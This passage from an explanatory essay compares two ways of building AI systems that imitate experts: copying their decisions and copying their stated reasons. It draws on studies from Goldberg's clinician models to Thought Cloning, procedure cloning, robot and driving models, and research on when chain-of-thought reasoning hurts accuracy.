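Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the pieces of information about a case, called cues, and $\hat{Y}_s$ is the model's prediction of the judgment. A standard calculation chooses the weights $b_0$ to $b_n$ that bring the predictions closest to the judge's decisions. This is action cloning with a very simple model. The fitting never uses the right answers, so any accuracy the model has must come from the judge and the choice of cues.

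In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a model could be more accurate than the person it copied. He reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using results from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. Each clinician had rated 861 profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg could check these ratings against diagnoses the patients had already received from hospitals and clinics.

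The task seemed to favor the clinicians. Many psychologists believed that the two illnesses showed up in patterns among the scores that adding the scores together would miss. If they were right, a weighted sum should have been a poor copy of a skilled reader of profiles.

Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The clinicians averaged .28 and their models .31, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The advantage held on profiles not used to fit the models. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 123 profiles and tested it on the other 738, the model was more accurate than its clinician 79% of the time. With only 86 profiles for fitting, the figure was 72%.

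None of these correlations is high. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached .46, and a simpler formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two reached .44. Goldberg therefore recommended copying clinicians only where nobody has reliable records of who turned out to be ill. A hospital that knows which of its ward patients later collapsed can learn from those outcomes in addition to learning from the nurse.

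### Why the copy can beat the clinician

Goldberg's explanation rests on an equation that other psychologists had developed to break a judge's accuracy into parts. Call the true diagnosis $Y_e$ and the clinician's rating $Y_s$. Fit one weighted sum of the 11 scores to the diagnoses, giving predictions $\hat{Y}_e$, and another to the clinician's ratings, giving $\hat{Y}_s$. Whatever a weighted sum fails to predict is its remainder. Four correlations then describe the situation:

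- $R_e$ is the correlation between $\hat{Y}_e$ and $Y_e$, or how well a weighted sum can predict the diagnosis.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between $\hat{Y}_s$ and $Y_s$, or how well a weighted sum can predict the clinician.
- $G$ is the correlation between $\hat{Y}_e$ and $\hat{Y}_s$, or how well the clinician's formula agrees with the best one.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the clinician tends to depart from their own formula in the direction that the best formula misses.

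Rescale the diagnoses and the ratings so that each has a variance of 1. The predictions $\hat{Y}_s$ then have a standard deviation of $R_s$, and the clinician's remainder has one of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The same holds for the diagnoses with $R_e$. The fitting method guarantees that neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the scores. When we multiply out the correlation between $Y_e$ and $Y_s$, only two products survive, the one between the two formulas and the one between the two remainders:

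$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model's rating is just $\hat{Y}_s$, with no remainder. Its covariance with the diagnosis is $G R_e R_s$, and dividing by its standard deviation $R_s$ gives the correlation:

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Subtracting the first result from the second gives the model's advantage:

$$r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

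The first term is the accuracy the model gains by leaving out the clinician's remainder, which dilutes the useful part of the ratings. The second is the accuracy it loses because some of that remainder was right. If the remainder were just noise, $C$ would be zero, and the model of any clinician whose formula had some predictive value would be more accurate than the clinician.

The figures below are Goldberg's for the typical clinician and for a hypothetical one whose rating of each patient was the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings.

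| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | .68 | .72 |
| $R_e$ | .46 | .46 |
| $R_s$ | .77 | .89 |
| $C$ | .08 | .13 |
| Gain from dropping the remainder | .07 | .04 |
| Loss from dropping the remainder | .05 | .05 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the model | .31 | .33 |

For the typical clinician, the gain is $.68 \times .46 \times (1 - .77)$, or about .07. The loss is $.08 \times .89 \times .64$, or about .05, so the model does slightly better.

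The order reverses for the averaged clinician. One clinician's lapses rarely coincide with another's, so averaging cancels most of them and leaves the model less noise to remove. But averaging keeps the departures from the formula that the clinicians share, and $C$ rises to .13. The model loses more accuracy by dropping these departures than it gains by removing the remaining noise. The averaged clinician was also more accurate than the typical model of a single clinician, so asking all 29 people worked better than cloning one, but it takes far more work because all 29 must look at every patient. Goldberg suggested a model of the averaged clinician as a compromise, and a designer who trains one clone on the decisions of many nurses does something similar.

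Whether a modern action clone removes noise from an expert's decisions depends on how it chooses actions. Training teaches it how probable each action is. Suppose the nurse on the surgical ward sends 80% of patients with a certain kind of chart to intensive care and, through inattention, keeps the other 20%. A clone that always takes the most probable action would send them all. One that picks actions at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do when they write, would repeat her lapses about as often as she makes them. But if she instead kept those 20% because of something she saw at the bedside that the chart left out, always taking the most probable action would discard good judgment.

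### Is the remainder the tacit part?

The valid part of the remainder, which is what the clinician knew and the formula failed to copy, is only a rough measure of tacit judgment. Clinicians who weighed the scores well without being able to say how would be using tacit judgment, but the formula would capture it, so it would appear in $G$. A clinician might also have been able to state a rule such as "a high score here matters only if that other score is low". A weighted sum cannot express that rule, so it would end up in the remainder even though it is not tacit.

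The nurse's reaction to a talkative patient who had gone quiet has the same form. A weighted sum could add points for "talkative this morning" and for "quiet now", but it would also give some points to a man who has always been quiet or one who is still chatting. A decision tree could check for both facts together and reproduce her reaction exactly. The remainder therefore depends on both the judge and the kind of model the researcher fits.

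Goldberg's clinicians also saw only questionnaire scores. They had no cues like the look of a sick baby, so the study provides little evidence about tacit perception.

### Does this hold for other experts?

Since Goldberg's study, models of judges have often outperformed the judges themselves, but their advantage over experts is small. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The models did at least as well as the people in about four-fifths of the tasks. On average, the models' correlation with the truth was .07 higher than the people's. Their advantage was .12 over novices, most of them students, but only .03 over experts (range of uncertainty −.07 to .10) and .01 over medical experts.

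This pattern fits Goldberg's equation. People with less practice may apply their own standards less consistently, which leaves a model more noise to remove. But in a study of temperature and precipitation forecasts by two experts and two students, the models did no better on average than the forecasters in any of four tasks. In one old study, clinicians who estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests beat their models by .14 or more, so the models must have missed something the clinicians used well.

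How the designer describes each case to the model can also determine whether the model or the expert judges better. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers got 44.4 right on average and their models 43.3, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that a few companies had extreme ratios, which distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models to the same decisions, 72% of the models beat the officers.

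The officers were not perfectly consistent, either. When Libby showed them ten of the companies again, they gave the same judgment 89% of the time (Armstrong, *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, 2001).

Agreement with the expert can matter more than accuracy when a designer only wants to save the expert's time. In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes fitted a model to a university committee's decisions on 384 graduate applicants. The model's scores correlated .78 with the committee's ratings, and the committee had admitted no one the model placed in the bottom 55%. Such a model could reject the lowest-scoring half of applications without changing the outcome, at least for applicants like those it was fitted to.

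### What did the formulas copy?

Dawes doubted that a model that beats the clinician it imitates has distilled the clinician's expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test in which he and Bernard Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. They generated 10,000 such models for each of five data sets and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The entries below are average correlations with the right answer.

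| What people judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

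The random models did about as well as the models of the judges on the whole, and equal weights did better than either in every case. The exact weights matter little. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated cues on the same scale, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate .80.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which factors to look for and whether each one should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did once a statistician fitted a formula to the survival times.

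This is a mixed result for action cloning. It suggests that much of the models' success came from consistency and a sensible list of cues, and that the judges' way of weighing those cues added little. Almost any reasonable formula will use "has gone quiet" once it is a column in the hospital's data, but somebody has to know to include it. In policy capturing, the researcher chooses the cues, often by asking experts. A modern clone that reads the whole ward note might find the cue by itself, but it could also pick up a misleading one, such as the visitors.

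### Models built from what people say

Because the choice of cues matters much more than their exact weights, a model built from an expert's own account might do as well as one fitted to the expert's decisions. The last row of Dawes's table comes from an experiment that tested both kinds of model. In 1961 Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson showed six people ellipses that differed in size, shape and color, and each ellipse had a value that depended on all three. For 11 days the participants judged 180 ellipses and learned the correct value after each one. On the twelfth day they judged all 180 without being told the answers.

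Armstrong reports that the participants' own judgments correlated .84 with the true values, while models fitted to those judgments reached .89. Yntema and Torgerson also asked the participants how much weight they put on size, shape and color, and Armstrong reports that models using these stated weights also reached .89.

The tie is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The experimenters had told the participants which three features to consider, and Dawes's random weights, which drew on no self-knowledge, reached .84. People whose stated weights were fairly inaccurate could therefore still have produced a good model. This helps reconcile the experiment with the studies in which professionals described their priorities badly. A doctor may misstate how much each symptom counts and still give a usable formula, as long as the list of symptoms is right.

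Asking people for weights also works about as well as other methods when the aim is to match their decisions. Armstrong cites a 1975 study that compared seven ways of obtaining weights, including asking experts to divide 100 points among the cues. All seven predicted the experts' decisions about equally well, and a later study found similar results.

The clean-up effect therefore occurs with both action cloning and explanation imitation. A computer that applied the participants' stated weights was as consistent as one that applied fitted weights, and it outperformed the participants by the same amount. The improvement came from applying a reasonable rule the same way every time, and either kind of imitation can supply such a rule.

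The comparisons so far have used people's explanations only to set weights. People can also describe a sequence of steps, such as "I rule out anything with too much debt, then look at growth". To test whether such accounts make better models, Larcker and Lessig asked 31 people to decide whether to buy each of 45 stocks, described by six cues. For each person, they fitted a linear model to the decisions and built a second model from what the person said after the experiment. Both kinds of model predicted the decisions well and broadly matched on which cues mattered, but the models based on verbal reports reproduced the decisions better.

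This is the best result for explanation imitation on familiar cases, and it comes from reports given after the decisions, which are supposed to be less trustworthy. One likely reason is that a step such as ruling out every company with too much debt is easy to state but hard to express as a weighted sum. Another may be that the experiment had too few decisions. Dawes suggests that a formula fitted to outcomes needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights beat equal ones, and this experiment had fewer than eight per cue. When decisions are scarce, a sentence from the decision-maker can replace a lot of data. But Larcker and Lessig found their linear models generally reliable, so scarce data may not be the main explanation.

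The comparison is also limited because the rival model was a weighted sum. A decision tree fitted to a few hundred decisions might have found the debt rule from those decisions alone. The researchers also measured agreement with the participants rather than investment returns, so a model that followed a bad investor's steps more closely would score higher even though it would invest worse.

Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded a skilled interpreter of the MMPI thinking aloud while sorting college students' profiles into well-adjusted and maladjusted. In 1963 he published a computer program, based on the recordings, that applied a series of rules in order. By Kleinmuntz's account, the program sorted profiles about as well as the expert. But he had also refined its rules by checking them against students whose adjustment he knew, so its success does not measure how much the expert put into words.

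A direct comparison on this task would have been valuable. J. K. Cooke later fitted a linear equation to the averaged judgments of six MMPI experts on the same problem, but Goldberg thought Cooke's analyses did not support a confident conclusion about whether the equation was more accurate than the experts.

These studies show no general advantage for either kind of imitation on familiar cases. Stated weights tied with fitted ones, and stated steps beat a simple formula at predicting what people would do. In fast physical control, action cloning's own field, the winning methods were not compared with any that relied on words alone, and words are likely to do worst at such skills. Except in the control tasks, where instruments supplied the measurements, every test used a short list of cues that somebody had already chosen. Most of the tests therefore could not show whether a clone picks up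 cues that its expert never mentions.

### Can anyone read an action clone?

Many of the clones in this section are simple enough that people can see why they do what they do, although the usual objection to action cloning is that nobody can. Goldberg's copy of a clinician consists of a dozen numbers at most, and the take-off tree fits in a sentence. Michie cloned pilots partly to produce a written description of a skill that the pilot could not describe, and Sammut adds that such descriptions might also improve training.

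Examining a clone can reveal a habit the expert would never have mentioned. In an early study, a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. He then fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula matched the ratings closely but hardly predicted the actual yield. It also showed, without relying on the experts' own accounts of their judgment, that they gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, used this work to argue that people could study thinking on the job as they had studied manual labor.

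In a more recent example, interviewers for the Israeli military rated how likely conscripts were to succeed. A model of the interviewers predicted later disciplinary trouble slightly less well than the interviewers did (a correlation of .216 against .230). Armstrong points out that the interviewers had favored conscripts who seemed independent, a trait with no obvious connection to discipline, and that the model applied this preference more consistently. The interviewers may have meant something other than good discipline by success. Either way, the preference was visible in the model's formula, and an officer who thought it misguided could have removed it.

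A formula like this describes exactly how the clone decides, but it may be a poor explanation of the clinician's decision, because a clinician does not multiply 11 scores by 11 weights. The psychologist Paul Hoffman made this point in 1960 when he called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgment without describing the mental process behind it.

In hard tasks, it is difficult to make clones readable without making them perform worse. Bain and Sammut report that the cloned autopilots needed 221 lines of code for take-off but 8,542 for landing, too many to check at a glance. The researchers also had to simplify the trees for the left turn drastically before they could print them as an example. A newer method first learned from the flight logs what the pilot was trying to achieve at each point, and then which movements achieved it. It cut take-off to 65 lines and landing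 to 680, though its landings were not yet as good. In 2003, Isaac and Sammut's *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* described clones built along these lines as "robust, reusable and readable".

Most action clones today are neural networks with too many weights for anyone to read in this way. They are opaque because they are neural networks, not because they copy actions. A network trained on explanations has just as many unreadable weights, so people can read the text it writes but not the process that produces it.

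A hospital that wanted to inspect its copy of the nurse could fit a small decision tree to her transfer decisions. If the tree had picked up the false rule from her first three cases, a doctor would find the question "Did the patient have visitors?" near the top and could delete it. The tree would lose any part of her judgment that was too subtle for it to capture. Goldberg's results suggest that this loss can be small when the cues are few and already in numbers, since replacing the averaged clinician with a formula lowered validity by about .02. The loss would probably be larger if the cues came from a ward note in ordinary prose.

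## Which imitator copes better with situations no expert has faced?

A hospital that uses an AI trained to imitate a nurse will keep using it while it buys new monitors, opens new wards and admits people with illnesses the nurse has never treated. Cloned autopilots showed the risk early, because they could fail if a flight began differently from the ones they had learned from.

Models that imitate expert actions go wrong in new situations for several reasons. One bad action can lead to a situation the expert never got into, where the next action is likely to be bad too. A model can also learn to react to something that accompanies the expert's decisions without causing them, or a new case can depend on a fact that the records never contained. Experts' explanations help more with these last two problems than with errors that build on each other.

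### Small errors that grow

When a model is trained to copy a careful driver's actions, its data shows the road only from the middle of the lane. If the model drifts toward the edge, the view no longer resembles that data, so it may steer badly and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

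Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert gets into, the clone departs from the expert's action with an average probability of $\epsilon$. If $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total cost and $J(\pi)$ the clone's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

If mistakes had no after-effects, the imitator would average at most $T\epsilon$ extra mistakes per run. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is 0.1, or one in every ten runs. The bound that accounts for after-effects allows an average of 100 per run.

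On some tasks, a small error rate leads to many mistakes, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a clone copies the expert perfectly except at the first step, where it goes wrong in one run out of ten. Averaged over 1,000 steps, its error rate is 0.0001. But if it never recovers from a wrong first step, it makes 1,000 mistakes in a tenth of its runs, an average of 100 per run. A clone with a 0.0001 chance of going wrong at every step, and no way of recovering, would average about 48 mistakes per run.

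Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. The trainer adds these answers to the data, retrains the clone and repeats. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road, a driver can correct a small swerve in a few steps, so $u$ is small. On a cliff road, $u$ could be close to $T$, and the guarantee would be no better than before.

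DAgger asks the expert what to do in the situations the clone reaches during training, so it prepares the clone only for those situations. It also needs an expert willing to answer many questions.

### When plain cloning is enough

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound describes the worst case, and newer theory is more favorable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes clones trained with the usual log-probability loss and identifies conditions under which the number of demonstrations a clone needs doesn't depend on the length of the task.

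A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the trainer has to choose among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Call a candidate bad if it would depart from the expert at some point in more than a fraction $\eta$ of runs. The chance that a bad candidate matches $n$ complete demonstrations is at most $(1-\eta)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\eta n}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-\eta n}$. Setting this equal to a small risk $\delta$ gives

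$$\eta = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% risk, $\eta$ is about 0.0017, so the trainer can be 95% sure that a surviving candidate departs from the expert in fewer than two runs out of 1,000. This bound does not depend on the length of the task, because the clone sees exactly what the expert would have seen until its first departure. A departure can ruin at most one whole run, so the expected damage grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

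Foster and colleagues also tested clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Once scores were adjusted for task length, the gap between the clones and their experts did not grow as the tasks got longer.

The result depends on several assumptions. The same rule must govern every step, and the quadratic growth can still return if the expert acts inconsistently. At least one of the candidate rules must also match the expert exactly or closely, which is impossible if the charts leave out the ward notes. The clone must work in the same environment as the expert did, so the theorem doesn't cover the hospital's new ward.

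In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) studied what a clone can do when the environment changes. If an expert in the new environment meets only situations that are missing from the demonstrations, even unlimited demonstrations cannot show what she would do. Their algorithm therefore collects policies that all fit the demonstrations, lets one of them act, and stops as soon as any of a small group of the others would choose a different action.

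On the surgical ward, the candidate rules would include the two that fit the nurse's first three cases, one about patients who have gone quiet and one about patients without visitors. When a patient has gone quiet but has family at the bedside, the two rules conflict, so the system stops and calls the nurse.

If the expert acts consistently, the method needs a group of at most 20 policies to keep the share of runs in which it stops too late to about 5%. Choosing those policies requires recordings of the situations an expert passes through in the new environment, but not of her actions. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover situations that no expert has faced. The guarantee also covers only the system's performance before it stops, so a hospital would still need someone to take over.

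### The wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model trained to imitate a driver from images of the windshield and dashboard. The model learns to brake when a dashboard light is on, which predicts the driver's actions very well because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. When the model drives by itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. An identical network trained without the dashboard in its images learns to respond to the pedestrian.

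One experiment tested whether extra information can make a clone worse by adding an input to five standard tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. The added input was the previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small symbol on the screen. All the clones predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. But when they performed the tasks, the clones with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

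De Haan and colleagues also cite results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two clones with the same design, only one of which received the car's recent path as input.

| | Clone that saw the recent path | Clone that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
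| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone can predict them well by repeating the last action. Of these two clones, the one that agreed more with the expert drove worse. This casts doubt on agreement with the expert as a measure of driving ability, although most studies of familiar cases rely on it.

A designer can look for the true causes of the expert's actions by experiment. With $n$ features, the expert might be using any of $2^n$ sets, which is just over a million for 20 features. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any set of features switched off. They found situations where different sets led to different actions and asked the expert what to do. Where no expert was available, they ran the network with different sets and compared the scores.

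An explanation could narrow the search much faster. If the nurse said that she moved patient A because he had gone quiet, that one sentence would rule out most of the million sets. She might be wrong about her reason, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them. A designer could check by showing her patient A's chart again with visitors added to the note.

Records of where people looked can point to a cause, as words can. *GABRIL* (2025) uses them to steer clones away from irrelevant parts of the image. This might help the robot in *CIVIL* (2025), which learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl and finds the cup by looking for the bowl. It would help less with the nurse, because a record of her gaze would show that she looked at the patient but not that she noticed his silence.

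### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a different problem in 1954. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor almost always goes to the movies on a particular night of the week. If he breaks his leg that day, anyone who knows this will expect him to stay home, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

Meehl's formula has too little information, unlike de Haan's driving clone, which had too much. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the professor had no broken leg in any of them. Even if somebody added a column for broken legs, those records would provide no way to estimate its weight. Meehl thought cases this clear were rare, and that clinicians should very seldom overrule a formula.

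A stated reason can help here because it connects the decision to other knowledge. If the records showed that the professor walks to the theater after his last class, a system could combine that with general knowledge about broken legs to predict that he would stay home. A language model could get this knowledge from its general training, which the formulas of Meehl's time did not have. An action clone built on a language model would have the same general knowledge, but its training on the professor's movements would not show that he gets to the theater on foot.

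### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune ran one of the clearest early tests of whether learning to reproduce thoughts helps with new tasks. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid of 27 by 27 cells divided into nine rooms. An agent could see only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it, and not through walls or closed doors. Each agent received a written mission, such as fetching one object and then putting another next to a third, and often had to find keys and unlock doors on the way.

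BabyAI comes with a planning program that can solve any of these missions. The researchers recorded its actions and used fixed rules to translate its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million trajectories of matched thoughts and actions. To make the data noisier, they gave each step a 1% chance of starting a short burst of random behavior with a random thought.

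The agent had two parts. One wrote a thought at each step, based on the mission, everything the agent had seen and its earlier thoughts. The other chose an action based on the mission, the observations and the current thought. Training used the two-part loss for explanation imitation, summed over all steps, with the penalty for wrong thoughts counting double.

Hu and Clune compared this agent with an action clone that learned from the same actions without the thoughts. Because the clone was also a smaller network, they trained a third agent with nearly the same two-part design as the first but no penalty for wrong thoughts. Its upper part passed a string of numbers to the lower part instead of a sentence. The agent trained on the planner's thoughts learned faster than the other two and performed better by the end of training. Its advantage over the third agent suggests that the thoughts themselves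 helped, not just the larger network.

Hu and Clune then made the missions harder in two ways. Behavioral difficulty was the number of steps the planner needed, which averaged 84 in training. Cognitive difficulty was a score for the mission itself, with 1 point for going to an object, picking one up or opening a door, 2 points for putting one object next to another, and 1 more for each requirement about order. "Go to the red ball, then put the blue key next to the green box" would score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Scores averaged 2.7 in training. They treated missions of more than 175 steps, or with a score of at least 4, as out-of-distribution.

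The agent trained on thoughts beat the action clone at every level of difficulty, and its lead generally widened as the missions moved further from the training data. It also adapted better when the researchers gave both agents some further training on the harder missions. In one mission, when a ball blocked its path to a purple box, the agent wrote a new plan to move the ball, did so, and went back to its original goal.

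This is strong evidence that thoughts can help, but the new situations were new only in that they combined familiar objects and tasks into longer missions. The longest were rare in training, with fewer than 57 expected per million, but they contained nothing like a broken leg. The published comparison on harder missions also left out the third agent, so it doesn't show how much of the widening lead came from the larger network.

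The bigger limitation is that the thoughts were the internal states of the program that chose the actions, so they were complete and faithful by construction. Human explanations can leave out tacit judgment or rationalize a decision. A surgeon might omit half of the decision points each time she teaches an operation. Random noise in 1% of steps does not imitate this, because people tend to leave out the same things every time. Hu and Clune hoped to use online videos of people talking while they work. Their results show how much good explanations could help, but they do not measure the quality of the explanations in those videos.

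Explanation imitation can suffer from compounding errors too. Early versions of the agent were given only the planner's correct thoughts during training, but had to write their own in testing. When one was wrong, they often went back and forth between bad plans. They had never practiced recovering from a bad thought, just as a driving clone has never practiced recovering from the edge of the lane. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the planner's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

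When Hu and Clune fed the planner's thoughts to the finished agent, it carried out a median of 96% of the tasks even in the most distant missions. Its ability to act on a good thought carried over almost completely, while its ability to come up with one did not. (They also tested whether stopping the agent when it wrote down a forbidden plan would prevent the forbidden act.)

### Copying a search

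Yang and colleagues had already found a larger difference with procedure cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the steps of an expert's computation before it acts. Their expert was a search algorithm that explores a maze outward from the start until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back. The researchers recorded a snapshot of the algorithm's map each time the search expanded. The model learned to produce each snapshot from the previous one and to choose the next move from the final snapshot.

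The procedure clone reached the goal in every maze it had not seen before. The action clone solved nearly all the mazes it had trained on, but in the larger mazes it never reached the goal when the layout was new. The right move in a maze depends on the whole layout, so learning which moves go with a few dozen layouts helps little with a new one, whereas the search that the procedure clone learned works in any maze.

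The comparison also included a clone that received the same snapshots but had to predict them as a side task. It did better than the plain clone in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones. So the extra data could not explain the result, and the model had to use the steps to reach its decision.

The gains were smaller in a simulated task where two robot arms sweep a pile of particles into bowls. The steps were just the coordinates of the expert's current target, either the center of the pile or a bowl. After 1,000 demonstrations, the procedure clone got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. The coordinates don't describe the arms' movements, which make up most of the task.

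Yang and colleagues also tried simplified Atari games, where the expert's search was too complicated to record in full, so they kept only the final plan, as a picture of the goal and the moves leading to it. The clone that learned these plans did better than the other clones when the game sometimes ignored the player's latest move and repeated the previous one. The search algorithm itself did poorly under those conditions. An incomplete explanation can evidently be useful if it includes what the action depends on.

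However, these steps had actually produced the actions, as the BabyAI thoughts had. A designer can read such steps from a program's memory but can't read the nurse's memory. Someone also had to decide how to record the steps, which Yang and colleagues admit could take trial and error in a new field.

### Robots and cars

Human demonstrators rarely record their thoughts, so robotics researchers have added reasoning to the demonstration data afterwards. In 2024 Michał Zawalski and colleagues used other AI models to annotate an existing collection of robot demonstrations with plans, subtasks and the positions of objects. They then trained a robot model to write such text before moving. It succeeded more often on new objects and instructions than a model trained on the same demonstrations without the text.

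In 2025 the chip company Nvidia presented Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes a short explanation of its decision before it plans the car's path. The explanations it was trained on link each decision to something on the road that prompted it. The model planned better in difficult cases than a version that predicted only the path. Its training also included reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to imitation alone.

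The annotations in Zawalski's data were plausible reasons written after the fact. Nobody had asked the demonstrators what they were thinking, so the annotations may sometimes have been wrong about their actual reasons. They helped anyway, presumably because they described things that mattered to the task. A reason that explains why an action was right can be useful in a new situation even if it wasn't the expert's reason.

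A robot trained with words may still ignore them. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction. They trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position, and then swapped the positions. Some models ignored the instruction and attempted the task they had seen from that camera position in training.

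All of the models learned from the same demonstrations, but they differed greatly in how often they followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. The camera angle biased every model Gerigk and colleagues examined toward the wrong task in its early layers, and in the more resistant models the instruction corrected the error in later layers. The robot model built from the component with the best scores on standard tests still often followed the camera angle, so general ability did not prevent the problem. Gerigk and colleagues reduced it with a training method that makes the task harder to identify from the images alone, so the model has to rely more on the instruction.

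A word can become a misleading cue. According to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot model called GR00T-N1.6 followed 100% of spatial instructions but only 5% of instructions that depended on the meaning of what it saw. It had learned to make a particular movement whenever the instruction contained the word "red", without checking where the red object was. A model trained on the nurse's explanations might similarly learn to associate "gone quiet" with intensive care without learning what going quiet looks like.

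These two studies tested instructions rather than reasons, but the risk is the same. Robots still depend heavily on demonstrations that cover the situations they will meet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that without such demonstrations, a low imitation error does not guarantee success.

### When reasoning in words makes things worse

People can find a face harder to recognize after describing it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested whether language models have similar trouble. They gave models tasks that people are known to do worse when they think in words, with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, models were worse at recognizing faces, judging whether strings of letters fitted a pattern the models had seen only in examples, and learning labels for objects when some of the labels broke the general rule.

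Verbal thinking did not hurt the models on three other tasks that it makes harder for people, and it sometimes helped. Liu and colleagues suggested that people struggle with some tasks because of limits that models don't share, such as a small working memory. The models seemed to have trouble mainly when the pattern was hard to put into words. Experts' explanations are also weakest for such patterns, so training a model to reason like an expert about the look of a sick baby could make it worse at recognizing one.

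Newer models still do worse on some tasks when they reason at length. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is often wrong, but hurt on some questions with trick wording and some about everyday physics. On those questions, the model sometimes started with the right answer and changed it to a wrong one as it kept reasoning.

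*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar problem with questions about what other people know or believe, where longer reasoning went with more wrong answers. Length was probably part of the cause, and not just a sign of harder questions, because limiting it reduced the errors. The models also tended to rationalize, starting from the answer options and looking for a justification. They did better when they had to reason before seeing the options.

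Long reasoning can also reduce accuracy in tasks that suit words well. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that more reasoning generally improves performance, but that accuracy often falls again once the reasoning gets too long. Wu and colleagues, as cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), explain the drop by saying that each written step can introduce an error and the errors accumulate. On their account, more capable models do best with shorter reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the drop to limits in the models' attention.

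The effect has not disappeared, but it depends on the task. The newest models of late 2026 may have overcome some of these failures. None of the studies trained models on experts' explanations, so they show a risk of reasoning in words but did not measure whether imitating explanations harms performance.

### When does a stated reason carry over?

An expert's reason for a decision also applies to a new case when it is what made the decision right and its terms still fit. "Fast breathing and a fever" does not meet the first condition, because those symptoms did not determine the right decision for patient A.

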